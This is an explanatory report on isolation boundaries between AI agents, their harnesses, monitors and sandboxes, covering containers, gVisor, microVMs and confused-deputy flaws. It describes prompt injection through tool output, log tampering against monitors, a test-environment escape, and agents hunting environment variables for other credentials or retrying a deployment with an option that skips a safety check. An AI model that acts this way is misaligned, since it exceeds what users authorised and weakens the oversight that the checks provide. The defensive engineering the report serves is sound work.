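# Isolation boundaries between AI models and their tools, monitors and sandboxes

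## What stands between a model and its tools, monitors and sandbox?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that the model can call tools and act on the results. Agents write software, manage email and calendars, search the web and administer computers. They often run on machines that hold passwords, private files and other people's data, so developers put barriers around the agents. The design of these barriers draws heavily on operating-system security, which has dealt with untrusted programs on shared computers since the 1960s.

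### The parts

The model only produces text. It takes in a sequence of tokens (numbers that stand for pieces of text) and emits another. It cannot open a file or start a program. The harness, an ordinary program around the model, does those things when the model outputs a request for them. For *Harness Engineering* (2026), Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues read the source code of eleven harnesses and found that they vary widely. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines of Python, one tool that runs shell commands, and no safety controls beyond limits on cost and number of steps. OpenAI's Codex combines policy rules, a second model that reviews requests for approval, and an operating-system sandbox on three platforms. A buyer who knows only that a product is an "agent" therefore knows very little about what protects the machine.

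A tool is a function that the harness offers to the model, such as running a command or sending an email. Many tools come from third parties through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that agents use to discover and call external tools. A sandbox is an environment where code runs with limited access to files, the network and the host (the machine and software outside the sandbox). A monitor observes the agent's actions and may record, flag or block them. It can be a simple program, another model or a person.

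An isolation boundary separates two components that do not fully trust each other and lets them interact only through a defined interface. Here, one component trusts another when its own safety depends on the other behaving properly, whether or not the other is trustworthy.

### One request, crossing by crossing

Suppose a developer opens a coding agent in a project folder and types "run the tests and fix the failure". The steps below follow the description of Codex in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026). Other harnesses differ in detail but run the same kind of loop.

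The harness first assembles a prompt from definitions of the available tools, general instructions, a description of the sandbox, the current folder and finally the developer's sentence. Each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it. The model cannot independently check this material, so if the description of the sandbox is wrong, the model can be wrong about what it may do. The model is also not guaranteed to follow the ranking. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) points out that security guidance in a prompt only steers the model, and that later text can override it.

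The model then returns either a final answer or a tool call. Here it returns a call with the name of the shell tool, the command that runs the tests, the folder to run it in, and an identifier. The call is only text, and nothing happens on the machine until the harness parses it and decides whether to carry it out. This boundary matters a great deal because the harness holds the developer's authority and the model does not. Pirch and colleagues compare the model to an untrusted user of an operating system, and the harness to the kernel, the core program that grants or refuses each user's requests. On that view, the harness should treat every call as untrusted and check it before running it.

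Products differ in who approves an agent's actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked the user for permission before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of those prompts, and many stopped paying close attention. In auto mode, another model decides instead. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about agent security, noted that Anthropic was making auto mode the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans from August 14.

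Once the call has permission, the harness starts the test command as a process inside the sandbox. It passes in the command, the folder and a set of environment variables, which are named settings that programs inherit and which often include passwords. The harness should not trust this process. Tests run whatever code the project's authors and its third-party packages put in them, and quite possibly neither the developer nor the model has read most of it. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) distinguishes between an instruction in a project file, which is a preference, a permission rule, which is a control, and a sandbox, which is an operating-system boundary. A model can disregard a preference. A permission rule determines whether the command can start, while a sandbox limits the running process whatever the command does.

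As the tests run, the process needs the operating system to open files and perhaps to make network connections, and the kernel allows or refuses each request. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that Claude Code can write only to the folder where it started and that folder's subfolders, and that an optional sandbox adds file and network isolation for shell commands. Under such rules, a test could write a temporary file in the project but could not change the developer's login settings. The harness and the process both rely on the kernel at this point, and how safe that is depends on whether the sandbox is a container, a virtual machine or something else.

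When the process ends, the harness collects the printed output, appends it to the prompt under the identifier of the original call, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The test output is now in the same context window (the text a model can see at once) as the developer's instruction. This makes prompt injection possible, where a model follows text in the data an agent reads as if that text were an instruction. Whoever wrote a failing test can make it print any sentence. All four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined mixed trusted and untrusted text in one context.

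The model reads the failure, requests an edit to a source file and then requests another test run. These crossings repeat, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model outputs a closing message such as "I fixed the failing test". Bolin observes that the main output of a coding agent is often the code it has changed on disk. A developer who reads only the closing message gets a description of the work without inspecting it.

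The harness sends the monitor a record of events, either before each action, so that the monitor can block it, or afterwards. The monitor in Claude Code's auto mode receives the user's messages and the tool calls. Anthropic strips out the model's prose and the tool results because either could mislead the monitor. Any such monitor depends on the harness to supply a complete and accurate record, and the record is often poorly protected. Pirch and colleagues tried to tamper with log files and succeeded against three of four agents. One fix is to keep the record and the harness separate from the code that the agent runs. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a hosted service in which the harness runs separately from the sandbox and the session is an append-only log, whose existing entries can't be changed.

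### What isolation limits

Isolation means limiting what one side of a boundary can read, change or exhaust on the other. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes three corresponding kinds of security violation: unauthorized release of information, unauthorized modification, and unauthorized denial of use.

Exhaustion gets less attention than the other two. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists accidents that users of coding agents have reported. In one, a component that collected task output read its own file in an endless loop, wrote 696 gigabytes and filled the disk in 23 minutes. A disk quota prevents this kind of failure, but a rule about which folders an agent may write to does not. Another user reported a case of unwanted change. With the sandbox off, Claude Code ran a deletion from the top of a code repository instead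 of a subfolder and destroyed at least 76 commits (saved sets of changes) that the user had not uploaded.

In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) extend the idea of isolation beyond files and processes. They describe five boundaries. Four separate the agent from its user, its tools, the execution of its actions, and other agents, and the fifth separates the whole system from its environment. They assign each failure to the boundary where isolation first broke. This is a sensible rule for investigating incidents, because a destructive command may be the last step of a failure that began with a web search result.

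### The confinement problem

Blocking unauthorized access is not enough, because a program can misuse data it was allowed to receive. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) described a customer who runs someone else's program, the "service", on private data. The customer needs a way to be sure that the service will not pass the data to the service's owner.

Some of the escape routes on Lampson's list are obvious. The service can remember the data until its owner next calls it, write the data to a file that the owner can read, or send a message. Much less obviously, it might encode information in the bill it issues, or vary its load on the machine so that a program running alongside can detect the pattern. Lampson called routes like the varying load covert channels, because nobody intended them to carry information at all.

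The simplest remedy is total isolation, in which a confined program calls no other program. Lampson rejected it as impractical, since even harmless-looking calls to the operating system can leak information. A more workable rule is transitivity, which requires the customer to trust or confine every program that a confined program calls. A confined program must also be memoryless, keeping nothing from one call to the next. For the covert channels that remain, the system can force the program's visible behavior to follow the caller's specification, or the customer can accept some leakage and limit its rate.

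In the test run, the process must read the source code to do its job, so banning reads is not an option. The code can leak if the process can reach any unrestricted helper program. Agents that keep notes between sessions also break the memoryless rule. Confinement only prevents leaks, so a perfectly confined program can still damage the files it has permission to edit. Lampson also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, so a claim of confinement covers only the channels that have been identified.

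### Three design principles

Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight principles for building protection mechanisms, and three of them recur throughout the design of agents.

Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. The test run needs to read and write the project folder and probably a temporary folder. It does not need the developer's email or the keys to the company's production servers, and in many projects it does not need the network. The principle limits damage from both accidents and attacks, and it leaves fewer programs to audit after a misuse.

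Under complete mediation, the system checks that every access to every object is authorized. To do this, it must reliably identify where each request came from. Its designers should also be wary of reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. Many current agents lack the structure for this. Pirch and colleagues studied OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works with its user's own files and accounts, and others like it. In many such systems, the model, tool execution, memory and file access all share one trust domain, with no separate component underneath that could do the checking.

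Under deny by default, which Saltzer and Schroeder called "fail-safe defaults", access is refused unless it has been explicitly granted. They argued that this makes mistakes easier to notice. A user who is wrongly refused access will complain, but when a list of prohibitions omits something dangerous, the system works normally and the gap may go unnoticed. Anthropic faced this problem with auto mode. On entry, the mode drops any of the user's standing permissions that amount to running arbitrary code, such as blanket shell access, but Anthropic concedes that its list of such permissions will inevitably be incomplete.

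### Four threat cases

A boundary can only be judged against some particular failure. Four cases cover most of what developers of agents worry about.

A model can make honest mistakes, such as taking a shared resource for a test copy or a colleague's branch for its own. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. A filter for hostile intent would not catch such mistakes.

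A model can also follow text that an attacker has injected into something the agent reads, such as a web page or a file. The attacker controls only that content, not the model or the machine, but the agent keeps all of its permissions, so the attacker can in effect use them.

When a tool is malicious, the harness runs code that an attacker wrote. The tool does not have to influence the model, because it acts directly with whatever access the harness or the host gives it. Pirch and colleagues report that in February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious third-party skills, which are add-on packages of instructions that can include programs. A malicious tool can also return injected text, so the two cases often occur together.

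Finally, a model may understand the user's request but pursue it by means the user did not allow. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other credentials. In another, an agent failed a safety check before a deployment and retried with an option that skips the check. Anthropic has a separate category for misaligned models that pursue their own goals, which Anthropic had not seen in practice when it described auto mode. A sandbox treats both kinds of behavior alike because both produce requests that the user never authorized.

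Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* splits risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training lowers the likelihood, while the possible damage grows as agents gain access to more systems. Boundaries mainly limit the damage, and the best ones do so whatever the cause. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic gives the example that nothing inside a sandbox can leak credentials that never enter it, whether the failure starts with a user, the model or an attacker.

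This only works for actions that pass through the boundary. In January 2026, Bolin wrote that the Codex sandbox applied only to Codex's own shell tool, and that tools from MCP servers had to enforce their own guardrails. The developer in the earlier example might make the same request with a third-party MCP server installed on the machine. If the model mistakenly tries to delete files through the shell outside the folders it may write to, the sandbox blocks it. If the server itself is malicious, the sandbox gives no protection, because the server's code runs outside it with the same access as any other program the developer has installed. Whether the sandbox protects against injected text depends on whether the text leads the model to call the shell or the MCP tool. By Lampson's transitivity rule, this agent was never confined, because it could call a program that was neither confined nor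 trustworthy.

Putting the whole agent in a sandbox closes that gap but leaves others. Pirch and colleagues ran up to 16 attacks on each of four agents and counted an attack as successful if it worked within three tries, so their results show which attacks are possible but give little indication of how often they would succeed. NemoClaw, Nvidia's wrapper that runs all of OpenClaw inside a sandbox, blocked attempts to overwrite the agent's code and harvest credentials from the host. It still let one user extract data from another user's session, because both sessions ran in the same sandbox. All four agents also messaged people they weren't authorized to contact, using channels they needed for their ordinary work.

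## What do containers, virtual machines and WebAssembly keep apart?

A program uses system calls to ask the kernel to do things such as open a file. A sandbox can filter these calls, answer them with its own code, or give the program a separate kernel to call. In every design, some code outside the sandbox handles requests from inside, and a bug in that code could let the program escape. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) sorts sandboxes by where the boundary lies: inside a kernel shared with the host, inside a programming language's runtime, or between two kernels.

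### Rules on an ordinary process

The lightest sandboxes run the program as a normal process but restrict what the kernel lets it do. macOS does this with Seatbelt. On Linux, seccomp filters system calls by type, Landlock limits the folders and network ports a process can use, and bubblewrap starts a program with a reduced view of the machine. The restrictions also apply to any programs that the restricted one starts. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* gives this as a reason not to rely on the harness's checks alone.

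*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox that combines the Linux features Landlock and seccomp. Landlock enforces rules that can be set in advance, such as which folders are readable, and seccomp blocks dangerous system calls that Landlock does not cover. Some decisions depend on facts known only at run time, such as the address a program is about to contact. For these, seccomp pauses the call while a supervisor process decides whether to allow it. The sandbox does not start on kernels that lack the features it needs, which is safer than silently enforcing fewer rules. It passed all ten of the paper's tests, but these were simple checks of whether the rules applied, and none attacked the underlying kernel.

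That kernel remains fully shared. The gVisor project, which makes a competing kind of sandbox, describes a program under such rules as "only one system call away from host compromise". This is a little overstated, since the attacker still needs a bug in a call that the filter permits. But some permitted calls expose a lot of kernel code. For example, `ioctl` carries separate commands for many kinds of device. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel vulnerabilities from their threat model and recommend a microVM (a small virtual machine) where mutually hostile customers share a computer.

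### Containers

A container is a group of ordinary processes with a more complete set of restrictions. Namespaces give the group its own view of process numbers, user accounts, network interfaces and mounted file systems. Control groups, or cgroups, limit its use of processor time and memory. Most containers also have a seccomp filter. A program called a container runtime, often runc, sets up these restrictions and starts the untrusted code, which then calls the host kernel directly.

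A system-call filter narrow enough to protect the kernel well will break some of the software that people want to run. Engineers at Amazon faced this problem when they redesigned Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on shared servers. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) reports that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while an earlier study had found that a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224. Containers on one machine also share the kernel's file-system code and its cache of recently read files. The kernel's status files under `/proc` have leaked information that should have been hidden from containers.

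On a Mac, a Linux container has to run inside a Linux virtual machine, which Docker Desktop or a similar product supplies. The container shares that virtual machine's kernel, so a container escape does not by itself reach macOS. The same container on a Linux laptop does not have this second layer.

### gVisor

Google's gVisor puts a substitute kernel between the program and the real one. This kernel, the Sentry, is an ordinary process that reimplements much of Linux in Go, a language that rules out most memory errors. If a sandboxed program requests its process ID, the Sentry looks it up in its own table without calling the host kernel. For requests that need the host, the Sentry makes a small set of system calls of its own. A companion process, the Gofer, manages access to the container's files.

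An attacker would normally have to compromise the Sentry first and then exploit the host kernel through the few system calls the Sentry is allowed to make. The two kernels share no code, so the same bug is unlikely to work on both. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment of agents in which gVisor is the first layer of defense, meant to contain an agent that runs malicious commands because of injected text.

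The host still supplies processor time and memory, and limits resource use. gVisor's *Security Model* also states that the sandbox gives no general protection against hardware side channels, where code infers another program's secrets from effects such as processor timing. gVisor cannot protect data that its owner puts inside the sandbox.

### MicroVMs

A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, the guest kernel. The processor enforces the separation, with help from a hypervisor in the host. On Linux the hypervisor is usually KVM, which is part of the host kernel. A second program, the virtual machine monitor, imitates the disks and network cards that the guest expects to find. (It has nothing to do with a monitor that watches an agent.)

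General-purpose virtual machine monitors are large. In 2020, QEMU, the monitor usually used with KVM, had more than 1.4 million lines of code, while Firecracker, which Amazon wrote for Lambda, had about 50,000. Firecracker is small because it omits many features. According to AWS, its only devices are a network card, a disk and a one-button keyboard for resetting the machine. Agache and colleagues also removed support for 9p, a file-sharing protocol. Kata Containers takes a related approach, wrapping each container in a lightweight virtual machine so that existing container tools keep working.

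The microVM design assumes that an attacker may control the guest kernel. In a July 2026 talk reported by The Stack, OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj said such an attacker could still target the hypervisor interface, the virtual machine monitor, and the virtual storage and network devices. Behind these, the host kernel still schedules the guest's work, supplies its memory and performs its disk operations. Bhardwaj argued that microVMs make escape much harder but not impossible.

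gVisor's developers dispute the idea that virtualization hardware settles the matter. They point out that the code imitating a device can be more complex than a simple system call, and that the monitor itself often runs without a sandbox. This is a fair objection to a large monitor with many devices. It has less force against Firecracker, where most of that code is gone, though KVM alone adds another 120,000 lines that have to be right.

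### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is an instruction format that a runtime checks and translates before running it. A WebAssembly module can address only its own block of memory and can act on the outside world only through functions that the host program supplies, usually with arguments copied across. The module cannot make system calls itself, so it can open a file only if the host supplies a function for doing so.

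The boundary therefore depends on the runtime. A module and its host program commonly share one process, so an error in the runtime's translation step could let the module read the host's memory. Agache and colleagues warn that running several workloads inside one process also makes it harder to resist side-channel attacks such as Spectre. The supplied functions are a further risk. Many runtimes offer a standard set called WASI, which covers files and clocks. A WASI function that opens a file does so with the host program's authority, so if it resolves the path wrongly, the module could reach a file it should not, and its memory limits would not prevent this.

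One remedy is to run those functions elsewhere. *Nanvix* (Segarra, Penna and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental operating system that runs each application in a tiny virtual machine and forwards most WASI calls to a second one. All of one customer's applications share that second machine, and the paper rates the isolation between them as comparable to that between containers.

Amazon rejected language-level isolation for Lambda because customers run arbitrary Linux programs. Coding agents similarly need compilers, package managers and test tools that mostly expect an ordinary operating system, so WebAssembly suits small self-contained tools better than a whole development environment.

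### Opening one file

Suppose the agent's test run opens a configuration file.

When a process in a container calls `openat` to open a file, the host kernel immediately starts handling the call. Greptile's *Sandboxing agents at the kernel level* follows the call through the Linux source code to `path_openat`, the function that carries out most of the steps. The kernel resolves the path within the container's view of the file system, checks permissions and returns a file descriptor, a number the process uses to refer to the open file. The boundary holds only if the runtime has set up the container's view properly and the kernel's path lookup, namespace code, permission checks and file-system driver are all correct. All of that kernel code runs with full authority over the host.

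Under gVisor, the Sentry receives the call. In the original design, it then had the Gofer open the file and pass back a descriptor, which was safe but slow. In 2023, a faster mode called directfs became the default. The Gofer now passes the Sentry descriptors for the container's mounted folders at the start, and the Sentry opens files beneath them by calling the host's `openat` itself. Checking a file's status became more than twice as fast, and the project's tests on real workloads took 12% less time. The developers acknowledged that this change makes gVisor depend less on system-call filters and more on Linux's own file-system isolation. One of the project's published principles is that the Sentry may not open files on the host, but this holds only when directfs is off.

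The Sentry must interpret the request correctly, and the Gofer must provide the right folders. If an attacker takes over the Sentry, the host's path lookup and namespaces become the main defense for files, as in a container. However, the attacker can make far fewer system calls than in a container.

In a microVM, the guest kernel handles all of `openat`, looking up the name on its own virtual disk. If the data is not already in the guest's memory, the guest's disk driver requests numbered blocks through a queue it shares with the monitor, which reads them from a backing file on the host. The host never looks up a name chosen by the untrusted program. A bug in the guest's file-system code may damage the guest, but it does not give the program access to the host. KVM, the monitor's disk device and the host's routines for reading and writing the backing file must still be correct. Mounting a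 folder from the host weakens this advantage because file requests then cross the boundary again.

### Measuring what stays shared

*Locked In, Leaked Out* (Anjali and Swift, 2025) looks inside the host kernel to test whether these designs separate sandboxes as cleanly as their diagrams suggest. Kernels use locks to stop two tasks from changing the same data at once, so two sandboxes that take the same lock are using the same kernel data. Anjali and Swift ran two copies of a workload side by side and counted the locks they had in common.

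On average, two containers running a video-conversion workload shared 15 locks, two gVisor sandboxes shared 8, and two Firecracker machines shared about 4. For a simpler image-processing task, containers shared about 4, while gVisor sandboxes and Firecracker machines each averaged below 1. Firecracker machines still shared some locks in the host's memory allocator and in the file-system journal, where the host records pending changes to its disk.

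This kind of sharing lets one sandbox slow another down. In the study's tests, adding up to seven competing programs that constantly requested memory slowed work in containers and gVisor. Work in Firecracker did not slow, because each guest kept reusing memory it had already obtained. The study used a gVisor release from November 2023, and it measured interference rather than looking for exploitable bugs. Its results still give some idea of how often two sandboxes use the same kernel data, including data an operator might assume they never share.

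### What isolation costs

The measurements below come from different machines and workloads, so only the first two rows can be compared directly. Most of the measurements come from people who built the system they measured.

| Mechanism | Source and date | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Landlock and seccomp | Wang and Zheng, May 2026 | About 5 ms added to start-up; no measurable loss of throughput on the Redis database |
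| Docker container | Wang and Zheng, May 2026 | About 44 times the total run time of a trivial command under Sandlock; about 76% of normal Redis throughput |
| gVisor | *Caging the Agents*, March 2026 | 2 to 5 ms per new network connection; 20 to 40% overhead on sequential file reads |
| Firecracker | Agache and colleagues, 2020 | Under 125 ms to reach application code; under 5 MB of memory overhead |
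| Nanvix | Segarra and colleagues, April 2026 | Under 30 ms to deploy both virtual machines |

Process-level rules can add delay. When Wang and Zheng's policy named particular hosts instead of just port numbers, the supervisor had to handle every message, and a network round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds. This would hardly affect an agent, because calls to a language model take far longer, between half a second and three seconds in the healthcare deployment.

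For agents, the bigger delay usually comes from loading software. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) started a container whose image, which included three common Python packages, was not yet on the machine. The container took 17.4 seconds to become ready, 15 of them spent downloading and unpacking the layer that held the packages. Restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of a running sandbox with its packages already in memory, took about 0.32 seconds plus 0.0031 seconds per megabyte, which works out to roughly 0.63 seconds for a 100-megabyte snapshot. A developer thinking of giving up a separate kernel to save a tenth of a second may save more time by keeping it and loading packages faster.

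Segarra and colleagues note that a provider can safely reuse a snapshot across customers only if it contains no customer code and nothing that such code has influenced. Each restored copy must also refresh its source of random numbers, or several sandboxes could generate the same secret keys.

Compatibility is another problem, mainly for gVisor, which has to imitate Linux closely enough to run real software. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, compared it with plain runc containers on 74,379 coding tasks. The success rate was 86.78% under runc. Under gVisor it was 85.18% at first and 86.91% after engineers fixed the problems they found. In one case, a mismatch in a single system call kept a terminal program running at 96.6% of a processor core when it should have been idle. The final rates are practically equal, but only after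 engineering work that a small team might not manage.

### What agents use in 2026

In October 2026, Prasakis classified the built-in sandboxes of Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and Grok Build as relying on operating-system or language-level isolation rather than virtual machines. Anthropic's sandbox-runtime, for example, combines operating-system rules with a proxy that filters network traffic by domain, according to *Tracekit Box* (2026). This approach suits a tool that must start instantly and edit the developer's own files, but the agent's code shares a kernel with everything else on the machine.

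Services that run many people's code tend to use stronger separation. E2B and Vercel Sandbox, which rent out sandboxes for agents, use microVMs, and Bhardwaj said that OpenAI had chosen microVMs over containers and gVisor. Tencent uses gVisor by default to train agents and starts millions of sandboxes a day. Its engineers preferred gVisor partly because it runs inside ordinary rented virtual machines, whereas they thought microVMs needed whole physical servers. Docker also offers a microVM sandbox for a developer's own computer.

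Many developers use no sandbox. Fewer than 40% of the 68 coding-agent users in Prasakis's survey ran one. This is a rough estimate because the sample was small and Prasakis recruited largely through personal contacts.

Even with the sandbox on, parts of the product may run outside it. Codex's sandbox left out MCP servers, and Claude Code's sandbox leaves out the built-in tools for reading and editing files, which depend on the harness's permission rules instead. NVIDIA warns that hooks (commands the harness runs automatically at certain events) and the commands that start local MCP servers often run outside the sandbox too. An agent that can edit the file defining such a hook can therefore make its own code run outside the sandbox later.

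NVIDIA recommends blocking the agent from changing any such configuration file, even with the user's approval, and preferably sandboxing the whole development environment and everything it starts. It also recommends a separate kernel. Enclosing everything is quite practical. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, Perot and Chen (2026) ran three complete agents, their web browsers and a local model server in gVisor.

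The harness can have security flaws that take effect before any sandboxed command runs. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes two in Claude Code, both since fixed. Before the user had agreed to trust a project, one flaw let the project's code run, and the other let a malicious project send out data, including the user's Anthropic API keys. A stronger sandbox for shell commands would not have fixed either flaw, because both came from what the harness did when it opened the project folder.

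### A handle left open

In 2024 the maintainers of runc fixed CVE-2024-21626, a flaw that made runc leak a file descriptor for a host directory while preparing a container. Rashidi explains that a specially made container could use that descriptor to escape to the host's file system.

The namespaces worked as designed. They control what a process finds when it looks up a path, but a process that already holds a descriptor for a directory can start from there, even if the directory is outside the container. The kernel accepted the leaked descriptor because a trusted program had opened it. The general fix is to close every descriptor the untrusted program doesn't need before it starts, and to check that its working directory is inside the container.

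Some handles have to cross the boundary. For these cases, slides from the 2026 FOSDEM conference recommend `openat2`, a newer Linux call that lets a program open a path relative to a given directory and have the kernel refuse any path that leads out of it. gVisor's directfs applies related restrictions to the descriptors that the Gofer passes to the Sentry, which is not allowed to receive descriptors for directories on the wider host.

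Network services and sockets (endpoints through which programs exchange messages) need the same scrutiny, whatever the sandbox. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July 2026, which the company traced to a flaw in a package proxy it had deliberately let them use. In Perot and Chen's setup, one agent receives the control socket of a Docker service so that it can start containers for running code. That Docker service runs inside another gVisor sandbox, which confines whatever the agent starts. If Perot and Chen had passed in the socket of the host's Docker service instead, the agent could have started containers on the host with access to the host's files, however strong its own sandbox was.

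## How can the arguments of a tool call weaken isolation?

Tool calls are meant to cross isolation boundaries, unlike the open handle that the runc flaw let through by accident. In an agent, each call's arguments are chosen by the model or by whoever wrote the text the model is following. A strong sandbox provides little protection if a program outside it will open any file or run any command named in those arguments.

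### Values and references

A tool can use a value without looking anything else up, as when a model calls a calculator with the numbers 12 and 7. A reference only identifies something that the receiver then has to find, fetch or run.

| Argument | What the receiver does with it | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Number to add, or text to store | Uses it as it is | The argument alone |
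| File path | Asks the operating system to find and open the file | The receiver's view of the file system and its permissions |
| URL | Looks up the host name and sends a request | The receiver's network access and any credentials it attaches |
| Pointer (a memory address) | Reads or writes at that address | Whatever the receiver keeps there |
| Command string | Hands it to a shell, which parses and runs it | The shell's rules, the installed programs and the receiver's permissions |
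| Callback (a function one side offers for the other to call later) | Runs the function when the call comes | The state and permissions of the side that runs it |

In every row except the first, the receiver acts with its own authority. For example, the path `config/settings.json` can name one file inside a container and a different one on the host. If a sandboxed process sends a program on the host a request to read that path, the program opens the host's file, and the operating system checks the program's permissions. The sandbox doesn't restrict this read because the sandboxed process doesn't open the file itself.

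Some values become references when the receiver uses them. The number 7 is harmless as data, but a receiver may treat it as a position in a list, the length of a block of memory or the identifier of a job to cancel. A tool's definition may describe both a file path and a comment as text. The risk depends on what the receiver does with an argument, so the declared type only partly indicates the risk. References are also risky because what they point to can change after a check.

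### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a program that mixed its own authority with its caller's. The events took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, though some details were changed. Users of a compiler there could name a file for debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files in that directory.

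The billing records were in SYSX too. One user gave the compiler the billing file's name as the destination for debugging output. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system allowed it, and the compiler overwrote the records.

Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler cannot refuse every file in another directory, because users have good reasons to send output elsewhere. Refusing everything in SYSX would block people who have a right to write there. Refusing only the billing file would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The debugging code was correct when the programmers wrote it. It became unsafe, without being changed, when Tymshare gave the compiler an extra permission.

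The problem arose because the compiler ran with two sets of permissions, the user's and its own, and had no way to specify which set the operating system should use for a given request. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between them, but some programs soon needed more than two sets, and the problem also involved resources other than files.

Hardy's preferred solution is the capability, an unforgeable handle that names a resource and grants a specific right to it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would pass in a capability for the output file. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for that file to pass in, so the compiler would not need to check names.

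A harness and its tools can be confused deputies too. Suppose a tool server holds a token that can read all of a developer's code repositories, and the model calls the server with the name of a private repository. If the model took that name from text that an attacker planted in a public bug report, the server will still fetch the repository, because its token permits it and nothing in the call shows whether the request reflects the developer's wishes or the attacker's. Rashidi describes one research system, SEAgent, that treats privilege escalation among agents as a confused deputy problem and tracks information flow between agents and tools.

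### Isolating code that expected a trusted caller

Developers often add isolation to software long after writing it, by moving a library that shared memory with the rest of the program into its own compartment. Before the change, the arguments of a function call came from trusted code. Afterwards, they may come from an attacker who has taken over the other compartment, but the code that receives them is the same.

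Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software*, call the resulting flaws compartment-interface vulnerabilities and treat them as cases of the confused deputy. They sort them into three classes with eight subclasses:

- Data leakage: a component exposes its memory addresses, which help an attacker find targets, or exposes confidential data.
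- Data corruption: a component uses a corrupted pointer, a corrupted size or index, or some other corrupted object.
- Temporal violations: an attacker calls functions in an order the receiver did not expect, tampers with the locks that coordinate work on shared data, or changes a shared value after the receiver has checked it.

ConfFuzz is a fuzzer (a tool that feeds a program altered data and watches for failures) built to look for these flaws. It runs an ordinary program that hasn't been split up, and treats one component as malicious and the others as its victims. It reads the types of each function's arguments from the program's debugging information. Whenever a call passes between the two sides, ConfFuzz may alter the arguments, the return value, shared data, or values passed through callbacks. For example, it may replace a pointer with an invalid address, or change an integer by one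 or to the largest possible value. A memory-error detector catches the crashes. ConfFuzz then repeats each crash with fewer alterations to find the smallest set that still causes it.

The study covers sandboxes and "safeboxes". In a sandbox, the untrusted component is usually a library that the application calls. A safebox protects the called component, such as a library that holds encryption keys, from the rest of the program.

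ConfFuzz produced 15,371 crashes in 39 scenarios, which covered 25 applications and 36 interfaces. The crashes came from 629 distinct flaws, 379 in sandboxes and 250 in safeboxes. Only three scenarios had no flaws, and more than three quarters had at least one that could make a victim write to memory improperly. Every safebox had at least one flaw that let an attacker read from an address of their choice, which defeats the purpose of a safebox.

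The study assumes that an attacker already controls one component completely, so not every outsider could use these flaws. The count is also incomplete, because ConfFuzz did not test for data leakage or for values that change after a check, and in many scenarios it tested only part of the interface.

The number of flaws in an interface depended more on the complexity of the objects that crossed it than on its number of functions, which did not predict flaws. The Apache web server's interface for add-on modules has a single function, yet it produced 71 flaws. That function gives the module a structure with more than 75 fields, many of which point to other structures inside the server. One of the modules uses a separate library to handle Markdown, a text format. Isolating only that library cut the number of flaws by a factor of 5.5, although the library has more functions. All three scenarios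 without flaws used interfaces that only take data in. In one of them, a program sends messages to a logging library and uses nothing that comes back.

In about a third of the sandboxes, the untrusted component could crash more than one other component. This often happened because the application passed corrupted data to a second trusted library, which had no direct contact with the untrusted component.

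Coding agents have a similar weakness. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (July 2026) reports on tests that Elad Meged of Novee Security ran on agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In one pattern, the harness approves a command because the command only reads data, and a later stage posts the output publicly. Each decision looks reasonable alone, but the approval meant only that the command would not change anything, and the later stage treated it as permission to publish.

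In the ConfFuzz study, the isolation held, but the victims did damage with their own permissions because they acted on data from the other side. Adding a few checks is often not enough to fix this. For example, one of OpenSSL's internal encryption functions lets the caller choose the addresses of the input, the output and the key. Even with the keys in a safebox, an untrusted caller could recover one by choosing these addresses. The fix is a different interface, in which the isolated side keeps a record of where the valid keys are and rejects any input or output area that overlaps them.

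Most of these flaws were memory errors, and agents' tool calls usually travel as text without memory addresses, so the study's numbers do not apply to them, but the same design mistake can occur in agents' tools. A developer who wrote a tool for a trusted script may later offer it to a model through MCP, and the tool will still accept whatever path or identifier it receives.

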